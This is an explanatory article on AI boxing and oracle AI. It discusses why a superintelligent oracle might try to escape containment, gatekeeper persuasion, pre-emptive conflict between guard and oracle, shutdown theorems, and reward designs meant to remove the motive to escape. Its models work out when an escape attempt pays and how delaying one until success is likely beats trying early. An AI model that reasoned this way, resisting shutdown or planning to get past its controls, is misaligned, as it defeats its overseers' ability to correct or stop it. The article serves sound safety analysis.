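# Boxing a superintelligent oracle: would it try to escape, and would predicting the attempt cause a conflict?

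## What a boxed oracle is, and the argument that boxing one leads to conflict

In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, an oracle is an AI built to affect the world only by answering questions. Most of the debate concerns superintelligent oracles, which would be much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. A box is the set of physical, software and human barriers that keep such a system from acting outside the one channel its operators assigned to it. A boxed oracle is appealing because people could ask for a cure or a proof, read the reply, and decide what to do with it.

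Critics have long doubted that a box would hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. Another worry, less often discussed in print, is that the oracle's guards, whether people or a second AI working for them, would have a reason to act first if they expected an escape attempt. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would know this.

### A machine in a sealed room

A boxed oracle could be a computer in an underground room with a metal lining that blocks radio signals. The computer has no network connection and controls no moving parts. A single cable runs to a terminal upstairs, where a technician types a question, such as which of forty compounds is most likely to slow a given tumour, and reads the answer as text. The technician is the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and could release it. Here the technician can also cut the power.

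Much of this room's design comes from Armstrong (2013), *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Armstrong would also fill the room with inert gas, surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper could set off, and bury it all in concrete. He prefers simple barriers to sophisticated ones because a superintelligence might conceivably defeat an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it cannot knock down a wall. He suggests thinking of the oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly and at high speed.

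The cable is hard to secure because the oracle is useless without it. Armstrong would limit what it can carry, perhaps until the machine can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply would then carry at most about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so a thousand questions would release at most about 1,600 bits, roughly two hundred characters of plain text. That slows any attempt to persuade the technician, but the oracle can still steer people through what it tells them to believe, and the total information it releases grows with every question.

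The setup could also include a containment AI, a second AI given the job of keeping the first one in its box. It would read everything that passes along the cable and could cut the power faster than any technician. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis, lists "AI confinement" and "AI enforcement" as two types of containment. The metal room is a form of confinement, and a containment AI seems to be a form of enforcement.

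Escape, in this setting, means gaining influence on the outside world that the operators did not grant, even if the computer never moves. If the technician acts on an answer that the oracle composed to bring about something nobody asked for, the oracle has already gained some of that influence, so the line between a helpful answer and a partial escape is blurred. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, raise this as a major concern about oracles in general. They also note that generative models, AI that produces text or images, are a type of oracle. On that reading, real systems already count as oracles, at least until somebody lets them run programs or use the internet.

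### Why people wanted oracles

Writers usually contrast an oracle with a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. Both act directly in the world, so a mistake in their goals can lead directly to harmful actions. With an oracle, a person decides whether to act on its answers. For this reason, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the first superintelligences might be oracles that can only send and receive messages. The paper proposes practising with harmless chess advisers, some trained to help the player and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which kind is giving the advice.

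Armstrong's more original argument is that groups with different values would agree on what a safe oracle should do. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each tried to build an autonomous AI they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, so the machines would differ. But if they tried to build a safe oracle, they would all want an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A full set of human values takes far more description than the oracle's specification, so a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI.

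Armstrong doesn't ask anyone to take the estimate literally, and there is reason not to. "Stays in its box" is short in English because the reader supplies the meaning. In the same paper, Armstrong calls defining space and time the biggest challenge in programming an oracle with rules, since to stay put, a machine needs a correct notion of where it is and what its actions cause. Groups that agree on what a safe oracle is may also fight over who gets to question it. The comparison probably still holds despite both problems, because specifying a safe autonomous AI takes most of what specifying a safe oracle does, plus a set of values.

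Answers are also easier to audit than actions. Armstrong proposes asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then checking a random sample of the answers. The sample is chosen after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot know which answers will be checked. If a thousand checked answers contained no errors, the error rate would be below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the restriction rules out the questions people most want to put to a superintelligence, which are the ones they can't solve, and a good record on solvable questions may not carry over to those.

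### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "futuristic oracles" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), before the debate over boxing them began. He meant machines that would work on the hardest problems of science and offer political and economic advice. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry on a discussion site where much of the debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Good thought there should eventually be only one oracle, under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. In the next paragraph he was more optimistic, writing that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably hold a summit and decide to join into one.

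A few years later Good called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that passage and thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed restricting superhuman machines by rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a gatekeeper who spends one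 minute typing a question gives the prisoner nearly two years to think.

Vinge also objected to rules, on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more able machine.

By 2002 attention had shifted from physical containment to the person talking to the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a short dialogue in which one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other replies that the quality of the hardware doesn't matter because "humans are not secure", and a mind that thinks faster and better than a person could make the person want to open the box. Yudkowsky also began playing the role of the AI against human gatekeepers to test the claim. LessWrong's entry on boxing divides the problem into two questions: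 whether people can prevent the AI from interacting with the world, and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out.

By 2010, philosophers had generalised the point. A box that let no information out would be pointless, because people couldn't even watch the machine. But if they can watch it, what they learn may move them to open the box. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote the standard treatment, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which covers physical security, persuasion by the oracle, which questions are safe to ask, and ways of shaping the oracle's motives. Armstrong argues that boxing alone does not make a superintelligence safe, but that a box is still worth having because it removes the physical escape routes, leaves persuasion as the main danger, and can be combined with other controls.

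### The argument in seven premises

The claim that boxing an oracle leads to conflict depends on all of the following. "Guard" here means the human operators and any containment AI that works for them.

1. The oracle has goals that a shutdown would frustrate. Staying switched on is then an instrumental goal, something wanted because it helps to reach another goal.
2. The oracle believes that shutdown is likely. The perceived threat, written *p*, is its own estimate of the chance that somebody will shut it down, reset it or delete it in the next step of time.
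3. The oracle would therefore use any flaw in the box that it found.
4. Some flaw exists, whether in the hardware, the software or the people.
5. The guard can predict that the oracle would use it.
6. The guard acts first, by shutting the oracle down or disabling it before it has tried anything. Acting first because one expects the other side to act is pre-emption.
7. The oracle foresees the pre-emption and prepares for it, the guard sees or suspects the preparation, and both sides arm.

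For the oracle to have "goals" in the sense of the first premise, it only has to choose its outputs, to some degree, based on their effects. In 1962, Good answered the objection that the word assumes too much about a machine by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated.

These premises come from different sources, and none of the writers discussed here defends all seven. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closest to stating the opening steps. It argues that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation would have to find a way to avoid being turned off. While it was weaker than humans, it would have reason to hide its goals. It might make a deal with them, but the deal would probably last only until it could take over, because agreements tend to hold when neither side is sure of winning. The paper describes a conflict between an AI and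 people in general, with no second AI guarding the first. The premise that a flaw exists comes from Vinge, Yudkowsky and *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which counts the gatekeepers, as well as channels the designers failed to anticipate, among the ways out.

The later steps have less support. In a pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody argues that advanced AIs would destroy one another pre-emptively, even without being programmed for self-preservation, because each could expect the others to do the same. On this view, a single AI built to hunt rivals would be enough to end any truce among the rest, much as one country's nuclear weapons pushed others to acquire their own. Premises 5 to 7 use the same reasoning, but the AIs in the essay are unconfined and can attack each other. In the sealed room, the guard controls the power and the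 oracle can only send text, so the reasoning needs further argument to apply there. In *The Zookeeper*, jarbon does discuss boxes, and calls containment "an ongoing race" that capability eventually wins. But that race is between general progress in AI and general progress in containment, and it would continue even if no particular oracle felt threatened by its guard.

Together, these pieces form a loop. The more ready the guard is to act first, the higher the oracle's estimate *p*, and a high *p* is the argument's second premise. A guard that shuts oracles down on suspicion therefore helps to create the motive it suspects. The loop's strength depends on what the oracle can learn about the guard and on whether *p* matters to the oracle at all.

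Either half of the argument can also be true without the other. An oracle might try to escape from a guard that didn't expect it to, which would be a breakout without an arms race. Premise 6 requires only that the guard believe an attempt is coming, so a harmless oracle could provoke a pre-emptive shutdown, though an oracle indifferent to shutdown would have no reason to arm in return. The full conclusion requires all seven premises. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven hold would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the calculation only illustrates how quickly the combined probability falls as plausible steps are added.

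### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

An oracle's design and training partly determine whether it would have goals that shutdown frustrates, but general arguments about which instrumental goals follow from almost any other goal also bear on the question. The oracle's belief about its prospects depends on how its operators run it and on what it can find out. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examines a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord for an oracle that can only answer yes or no and that its operators reset after every answer. If such an oracle understood its situation, it would put the chance of a reset after its next answer at 1. So a high *p* can't be enough for conflict by itself. Conflict also depends largely on whether the oracle cares about anything beyond the present answer.

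To go from motive to attempt (premise 3), the oracle would have to expect a better outcome from trying to escape than from staying put, taking into account what it would lose by failing. Mathematical models can show when this condition holds, and experiments that threaten language models with shutdown provide empirical evidence on the same step. Evidence on whether a flaw exists comes from past containment efforts, including the gatekeeper role-plays, ordinary computer security, and the 2026 cases in which AI agents got out of their test environments.

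Both theoretical and practical evidence bear on whether the guard can predict an escape attempt. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) makes a theoretical argument from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that establishes what no program can work out, however long it runs. The practical evidence consists of measurements of how often monitors catch misbehaving systems and how often they raise false alarms.

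Pre-emption and arming are problems in game theory. The main questions are whether striking first is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, and whether either side could make a believable promise to hold back. A side has a commitment problem when it cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later have reason to break, and both sides can have this problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions that a superintelligence working for a promised reward may not trust humans to deliver it. Conflicts between states and tests in which one AI monitors another offer some evidence about how such standoffs go, though in neither does one party live inside a box that the other built.

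## Why an oracle might want to leave its box, and when trying would pay

The usual explanation of why an AI would resist shutdown is that being switched off would interfere with its goals, not that it fears death. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to try to improve themselves "unless explicitly counteracted". He also expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. If a system chooses whichever action it predicts will produce the most of some quantity X, and it predicts that there will be less X once somebody switches it off, then it will rate actions that keep it running more highly, whatever X is.

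In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses that together generalise this. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a superintelligence to have kind goals just because it is clever. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in existence is the standard example.

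Neither thesis is specifically about oracles, and applying them to one requires a further assumption. An oracle running in its box already exists and is already working on its goal, so it has a reason to leave only if it expects to be shut down or has something to gain outside.

### What the outside offers a question-answerer

Even if the oracle's only goal is to correctly answer the technician's question about which of forty compounds would best slow a tumour, it has a use for freedom. Its computer limits how finely it can simulate the tumour, and its stored data may lack a measurement it needs. Outside the room there are more computers, and laboratories that could take that measurement.

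An oracle that values correct answers over its whole working life has another reason to leave its box, because it would do best with a steady supply of easy questions. It might try to get a different technician who asks only for simple sums. Yudkowsky mentions an extreme version in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where a machine fills the universe with tiny agents who ask simple questions and get answers. He thinks an oracle would be dangerous even if it did nothing so strange, because it would still be a very powerful optimiser that doesn't share people's values.

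One motive comes from forecasting, since an oracle can make a forecast accurate by changing the thing it forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a toy case in which investors and consumers react to an oracle's profit forecasts. A company's actual profit is 70 percent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is wrong. The accurate forecast solves x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. The oracle gets a perfect score for that answer, which also raises the company's profit by three quarters. Armstrong and O'Rourke count such questions among the worst to ask, because the oracle is determining the outcome more than describing it.

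Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. If depositors believe the oracle, "this bank will fail within a month" and "this bank will survive" could each come true. A closed bank is also easier to forecast than an open one, since its deposits next year will be zero. An oracle rewarded for a series of accurate forecasts about the bank would therefore have a reason to prefer that it fail, even though nobody designed the oracle to have that preference. With more influence on the world, it could also bring about predictable outcomes that a forecast alone would not cause.

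An oracle would scheme for easier questions only if it cared about future questions, so a myopic oracle, which cares only about the present question, would not have this motive. It could still want more hardware if there were time to use it before the answer was due. It could also want to make its forecast come true if the forecast were scored after people had read it.

In discussing safeguards, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their model oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping and that at least one of its possible outputs leads to its release. They conclude that any intelligent oracle would choose such an output. The assumptions, which they call pessimistic, are a sensible worst case for an engineer. But because they assume the motive to escape, their conclusion isn't evidence that a real oracle would want to leave.

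### The objection that an oracle need not want anything

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that this line of thought wrongly treats machines like animals. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. The technology news site The Decoder later reported LeCun's view that AI would surpass people in every domain but people would stay in charge. He said that survival would not be the machines' primary goal and that people would dictate their goals.

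The point about instinct is fair, but Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on instinct. In an online discussion of LeCun's view, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a commenter observed that people have no instinct to poison the ants they find at home. Most probably don't enjoy it either, but they do it quite effectively.

LeCun's claim that people will set the goals is harder to answer because it concerns where goals come from, but it assumes that people can set them accurately. Even a goal that is exactly what its designers intended can give a machine a reason to stay on. For example, a machine whose goal is to cure people can't do that while it is off.

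A more careful version of the objection for oracles rests on the difference between predicting and planning. A predictor works out what is likely and prints it, while a planner ranks possible futures by how much it values them and picks the output that leads to the best one. Somebody has to build that ranking in, or training has to produce it. A route finder, for example, computes the fastest way to the airport but has no preference about whether a new road gets built.

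One reply to this, in LessWrong's entry on oracles, is that very few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so whatever method picks out the correct ones is an optimisation process with a goal. By that standard, a pocket calculator has the goal of getting sums right. Having a goal in this sense doesn't seem enough to give an oracle a reason to escape. For that, it would have to consider what will happen when somebody reads the result, and a program can search for the most accurate belief without ever doing so.

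When an oracle predicts a world in which people will read its answer, it has to find an answer that stays true once they know it. If several answers qualify, choosing one also means choosing between futures, even if nobody wrote down a ranking of them. If its builders then reward answers for matching later events, training will favour whatever ways of choosing make events match. So an oracle need not have lasting goals, but building an oracle doesn't guarantee that it will have none. Much depends on how the builders score its answers.

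### What the theorems about shutdown prove

For about a decade, the argument from instrumental goals was made mostly in words. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) then presented a formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do. The theory uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, chooses an action at each step, and collects a reward that depends on its state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave once it enters.

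Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make a given choice optimal, so they don't need to know what the agent values. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, called Off, A and B, and that rewards of 1, 2 and 3 go to these states in some order. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward will settle in the state with the reward of 3. That state is Off in two of the six possible orders, so the agent shuts itself down in those two and avoids shutdown in the other four. If the agent could settle in 99 states besides Off, and every state had a different reward, only one order in a hundred would favour shutdown.

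The general result applies to agents that maximise average reward. For any single resting state, at least as many shufflings of the rewards make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up there. An agent can't leave shutdown, so it can end up elsewhere only by never entering shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who dies enters one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of patterns of play. So most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual scoring.

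The paper also defines power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values the next step's reward relative to this step's. V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine such states, it would have power 9/10. Avoiding shutdown counts as seeking power in this sense because it leaves the agent more states to choose from.

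"Most" here means only that at least half of the shufflings agree, leaving ties aside. The share can be far higher when an agent has many alternatives to shutdown, as in the example with 99 resting places, but the general theorem guarantees only half.

### Why that doesn't settle what a trained system would do

These results are about optimal policies in finite models. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also concede that they count every shuffling equally, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

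Later work drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to any decision-maker that is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it from one outcome to another. Anything that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to training and predicts that, for most settings of the reward, learned policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function used to train them. The mathematics can't determine how far they optimise it.

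The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems tell us much about trained agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from one claim, that something would be useful for many goals, to another, that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An AI with several goals could likewise recognize that power is useful and still not seek it.

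Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, and other arrangements of those values aren't likely just because they exist. Training, like upbringing, doesn't produce values at random. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most shufflings favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit any of them.

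Another example shows how much the count of states depends on how the modeller defines them. Thorstad replaces the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Once the network is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If that is right, builders have an easy way to retire a dangerous AI. But if a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally, the number of states was already a poor guide to what the agent would choose. The same problem arises with a box. An escaped oracle could presumably reach more states than a boxed one, which would favour escape, but the number of states inside the box depends on how finely the modeller describes what happens there.

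Thorstad's main target, though, is the stronger claim that AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. An oracle could escape without going that far, for example by talking a technician into giving it a network connection. This may also be more likely, just as more people pad an expense claim than rob a bank.

His confidence in training also rests partly on an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. Would it consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research? It answered that it would not, and gave the right moral reasons, but a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it would do under threat.

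Training sometimes produces goals that nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks this happens mainly in very simple systems, and that broad training makes it less likely. He may be right, but an oracle could make a subtler version of the same mistake, such as coming to value the technician's approval because approval usually went along with correct answers. The theorems don't show how likely that is, but they give some reason to expect that if a system ends up with lasting goals that nobody checked, shutdown will conflict with them.

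### The price of staying and the price of leaving

If an oracle does have lasting goals, whether it tries to leave depends on what it expects from staying. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a small model of this choice. The paper is about an AI that might take control from people in general, which Saklakov calls confrontation. His examples include disabling an off-switch and evading oversight, so the model fits a boxed oracle's escape well enough.

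The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs. While it remains under human control, people shut it down permanently with probability p in each step, after which it earns nothing. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t.

An agent that stays collects 1 now. It is still running one step later with probability 1 − p, so that step adds γ(1 − p), the next adds γ²(1 − p)², and so on. The series sums to

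value of staying = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

An agent that escapes spends the current step on escaping and pays a one-off cost C. From the next step on it earns 1 every time, with no further risk of shutdown:

value of escaping = γ + γ² + γ³ + … − C = γ/(1 − γ) − C.

Saklakov's main example has γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Staying is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25, and escaping is worth 99 − C. Escaping is worth more whenever C is below 48.75, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to get rid of a 1 percent risk, because the risk recurs at every step. An agent that faces it a hundred times has about a 37 percent chance of still running at the end.

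Escape is also worthwhile only if the agent is patient enough. If escape carries no penalty, the two values are equal when γ = (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). At p = 0.01, the agent needs a γ above about 0.91. At p = 0.5 it needs about 0.59, and even at p = 1, where shutdown after the current step is certain, it needs more than 0.5.

An agent with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 therefore never tries. Staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, while a free escape that is certain to succeed is worth only 1, because the agent would give up this step's reward to protect a future it hardly values. Saklakov describes this agent as roughly indifferent in his table of examples, but escaping is worth a quarter less to it than staying, and elsewhere he treats an advantage of 5 percent as significant.

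### Would almost all misaligned agents confront?

Saklakov's own thresholds don't support his first proposition, which says that for almost all reward functions, a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to take over sooner or later. He calls an agent misaligned if nothing in its reward penalises harming or disempowering people, and the only exceptions he allows are goals "pathologically constructed" to prefer shutdown. Yet four of the six cases in his table give a negative incentive. They are a very patient agent (γ = 0.99, p = 0.01) with an escape cost of 50, an agent with γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and a cost of 5, and two short-sighted agents with γ = 0.5. None of these agents has a pathological goal, since they all earn reward simply by running.

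According to Saklakov, earlier theorems show that, with rewards drawn at random, the optimal policy "almost surely" avoids shutdown. But Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards favour avoiding it. Their theorems also compare an agent that ends up shut down with one that ends up somewhere else. In Saklakov's model, an agent that stays put only risks shutdown, and in exchange it gets a reward now and saves the cost of an escape.

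The proposition does hold in the limit of extreme patience. As γ approaches 1, the value of escaping grows without bound, while the value of staying never exceeds 1/p. So for any fixed risk above zero and any finite cost, a patient enough agent will escape. How patient it must be depends on the risk. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, staying is worth 99.02 and a free, certain escape is worth 99, so even an agent this patient would stay. In his lemmas, Saklakov makes a more modest claim that holds up, which is that misaligned agents confront when they are patient enough and the cost is low enough.

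### If the escape can fail

The model also assumes that an escape always succeeds. Saklakov assumes this for simplicity, and has in mind an AI that can reliably overpower people. A sealed room is meant to make escape attempts likely to fail, so a model of a boxed oracle can't assume success.

The following extension is not in his paper. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, set C to zero, and suppose that a failed attempt ends in permanent shutdown. An attempt is then worth q × γ/(1 − γ), or 99q when γ = 0.99, so trying is better for the oracle when 99q is greater than the value of staying. Like p, q is the oracle's own estimate, so a flaw it only imagines affects its decision as much as a real one.

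| Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Value of staying (γ = 0.99) | Success chance needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none is high enough |
| 0.001 | 90.99 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

If the risk of being reset is 1 percent per step, the oracle needs slightly better than even odds of escaping before it will try. At 50 percent, a chance of about one in fifty is enough. If it is certain that its operators will reset it after the current answer, it will try at any chance better than one in ninety-nine, provided it still cares about the steps after that.

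This supports most of the third premise, that a threatened oracle would use any flaw it found. A threat makes poor chances worth taking, but not every chance. Even at p = 1, the oracle would ignore a flaw that works one time in two hundred, because it would lose the reward for its current answer by trying. This exception is small, and it disappears if the oracle can answer the question and attempt the escape in the same message. It would then keep the reward whether or not the escape worked, so at p = 1 any chance above zero would be worth taking.

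The consequences of failure matter more when the threat is low. Suppose nobody notices a failed attempt, and the oracle loses only the step it used to try. At p = 0.01, it would then gain 48.75 by succeeding, compared with staying in the box, and lose 1 by failing. The threshold falls from 51 percent to about 2 percent. So an oracle with good prospects has a strong reason to behave, but only if it expects its guard to notice a failure. At p = 0.5, the threshold falls only from 2 percent to 1 percent, because an oracle that will probably be gone soon has little to lose by getting caught.

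Saklakov treats the decision as now or never, and notes that it would be more complicated if waiting improved the odds. Waiting may well improve them for an oracle that is studying its box. Suppose a flaw would work 30 percent of the time today and 90 percent of the time after twenty more steps of study. At p = 0.01, trying now is worth 29.7, staying for good is worth 50.25, and waiting twenty steps before trying is worth about 76. At p = 0.5, the oracle would almost certainly not last twenty steps, so waiting is worth only 1.98 and it does best to try at once. A heavy threat therefore tends to produce early attempts, most of which would fail. Under a light threat, the oracle may behave perfectly for a long time and then make one attempt that is likely to succeed.

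All these figures assume that a step outside the box is worth as much as a step inside. If each outside step were worth 2, because the oracle gained computing power, easier questions or control over what it forecasts, an attempt would be worth 198q and every threshold would halve. At p = 0.01, the oracle would need only a 25 percent chance of success. It would also try without any threat of shutdown if its chance were above about 51 percent, so a believable promise never to switch it off would not be enough to keep it in. But if the oracle values only the technician's marks, and the marks stop when it leaves, a step outside is worth nothing and no threat of shutdown would make an escape worthwhile.

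## Oracle designs meant to remove the motive to escape

Several researchers have proposed reward schemes in which an oracle stops earning reward when it leaves its box, so it has no reason to leave. Others accept that an AI will care about the future and try to make it value its off switch. Still others try to build a machine with no goals. Most of these designs give up some of the usefulness that made an oracle attractive.

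### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" relies on the fact that an answer can't persuade anyone who never sees it. When the technician asks a question, there is a small chance, set by a random device, that nobody will ever read the reply. In that case, an automatic system stores the reply, waits for the event in question, and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the reply was. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the technician reads the reply. The oracle doesn't know in advance which case it is in.

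Suppose the technician asks 1,000 questions and the device hides 1 percent of the answers. The oracle is rewarded only for the accuracy of the roughly ten hidden answers. A message that would persuade the technician to open the room gains it nothing, because the reward for any answer the technician sees is fixed at zero, and nobody sees the hidden ones. Since the oracle can't tell which answers will be hidden, it does best to answer all 1,000 questions accurately.

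The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the technician asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, which gives the highest average score to a forecaster who states the true expected value. If a drug will help either 20 or 40 patients with equal probability, an answer of 30 loses 100 points either way, while an answer of 40 loses 0 or 400, an average of 200. The oracle therefore reports what it expects F to be if nobody reads its answer. An unread answer can't influence F, so the oracle gains nothing from self-fulfilling forecasts.

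Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies and learned only from the forecasts nobody read. Its error on those forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that investors read did not. The network had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast raises profits in their toy market, so actual profits are 30 percent higher than each published forecast.

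The oracle also learns slowly, because only unread answers are scored. If 1 percent of answers go unread, 500 scored answers take about 50,000 questions. Somebody must also be able to score them. For the question about forty compounds, a laboratory would have to test the compounds whenever the device hid the oracle's choice. The technician can't ask a second oracle the question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might expect this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

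A more serious objection is that the scheme covers only what the oracle can gain through its answers. SilentCal (2018), in the LessWrong post *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, points out that the scheme doesn't constrain how the oracle arrives at those answers. A gap in the box could give the oracle more computing power before it answers. The score in an unread case may take months to arrive, and in that time the oracle could use the gap to influence the event or the scoring system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box is perfect apart from the answers and that nobody can manipulate the scorer. Their design removes the motive to use answers to escape under those assumptions, but the oracle still has a motive to escape by other means if they don't hold.

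SilentCal's alternative is an oracle that is certain its actions affect nothing. If outside computers happened to finish a calculation for it, it would look for another explanation, such as a similar AI elsewhere in the world, and would see no point in deliberately using those computers. SilentCal calls the idea "likely wrong" and notes that the oracle might do what it would want that imagined AI to do, and so escape anyway. The idea also can't work for a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever succeeds, which roughly describes much reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward.

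### Letting the oracle choose from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, mainly restricts what the oracle can do and changes little about what it wants. The technician draws up a list of N answers, checks that none of them could lead to the oracle's release, and lets the oracle pick one. Its choice conveys at most log2 N bits. That is 1 bit for yes or no, about 5.3 bits for the forty compounds, and 10 bits for a list of 1,024. If the technician is right that every answer on the list is safe, even an oracle that wants to escape can't do so through its answer.

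In this design, people read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle picks from a list of N companies the one whose shares will do best over a week. If its pick finishes in place r, it earns (N − r)/(N − 1). With forty companies, first place earns 1, twentieth earns about 0.51, and last earns nothing.

The oracle's tip can move the price, though. Suppose that without a tip, company A's shares would rise 10 percent and company B's 9 percent, and that a tip adds 3 percentage points. Naming A would raise its shares 13 percent, and naming B would raise its shares 12 percent. Either answer would make itself correct and earn the maximum score, so the oracle would be choosing which company's shares rise most. If B's shares would rise only 5 percent without a tip, naming B would take them to 8 percent, still behind A's 10,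 so only the honest answer, A, would earn the maximum score. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions like this second one, which they call "top answer preserving" because the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best.

The design's main limitation is that the oracle can't tell people anything they haven't already written down. A list of every sufficiently short message would relax that limit, but nobody knows how short a message must be to be harmless. Safe messages can also combine into a dangerous one. Two picks from a list of 32 allow 1,024 pairs, and checking the 32 entries reveals little about whether the pairs are safe. The oracle must therefore pursue only the reward for its present answer, or it could spread a plan over many questions. Several cooperating oracles could also spread a plan this way.

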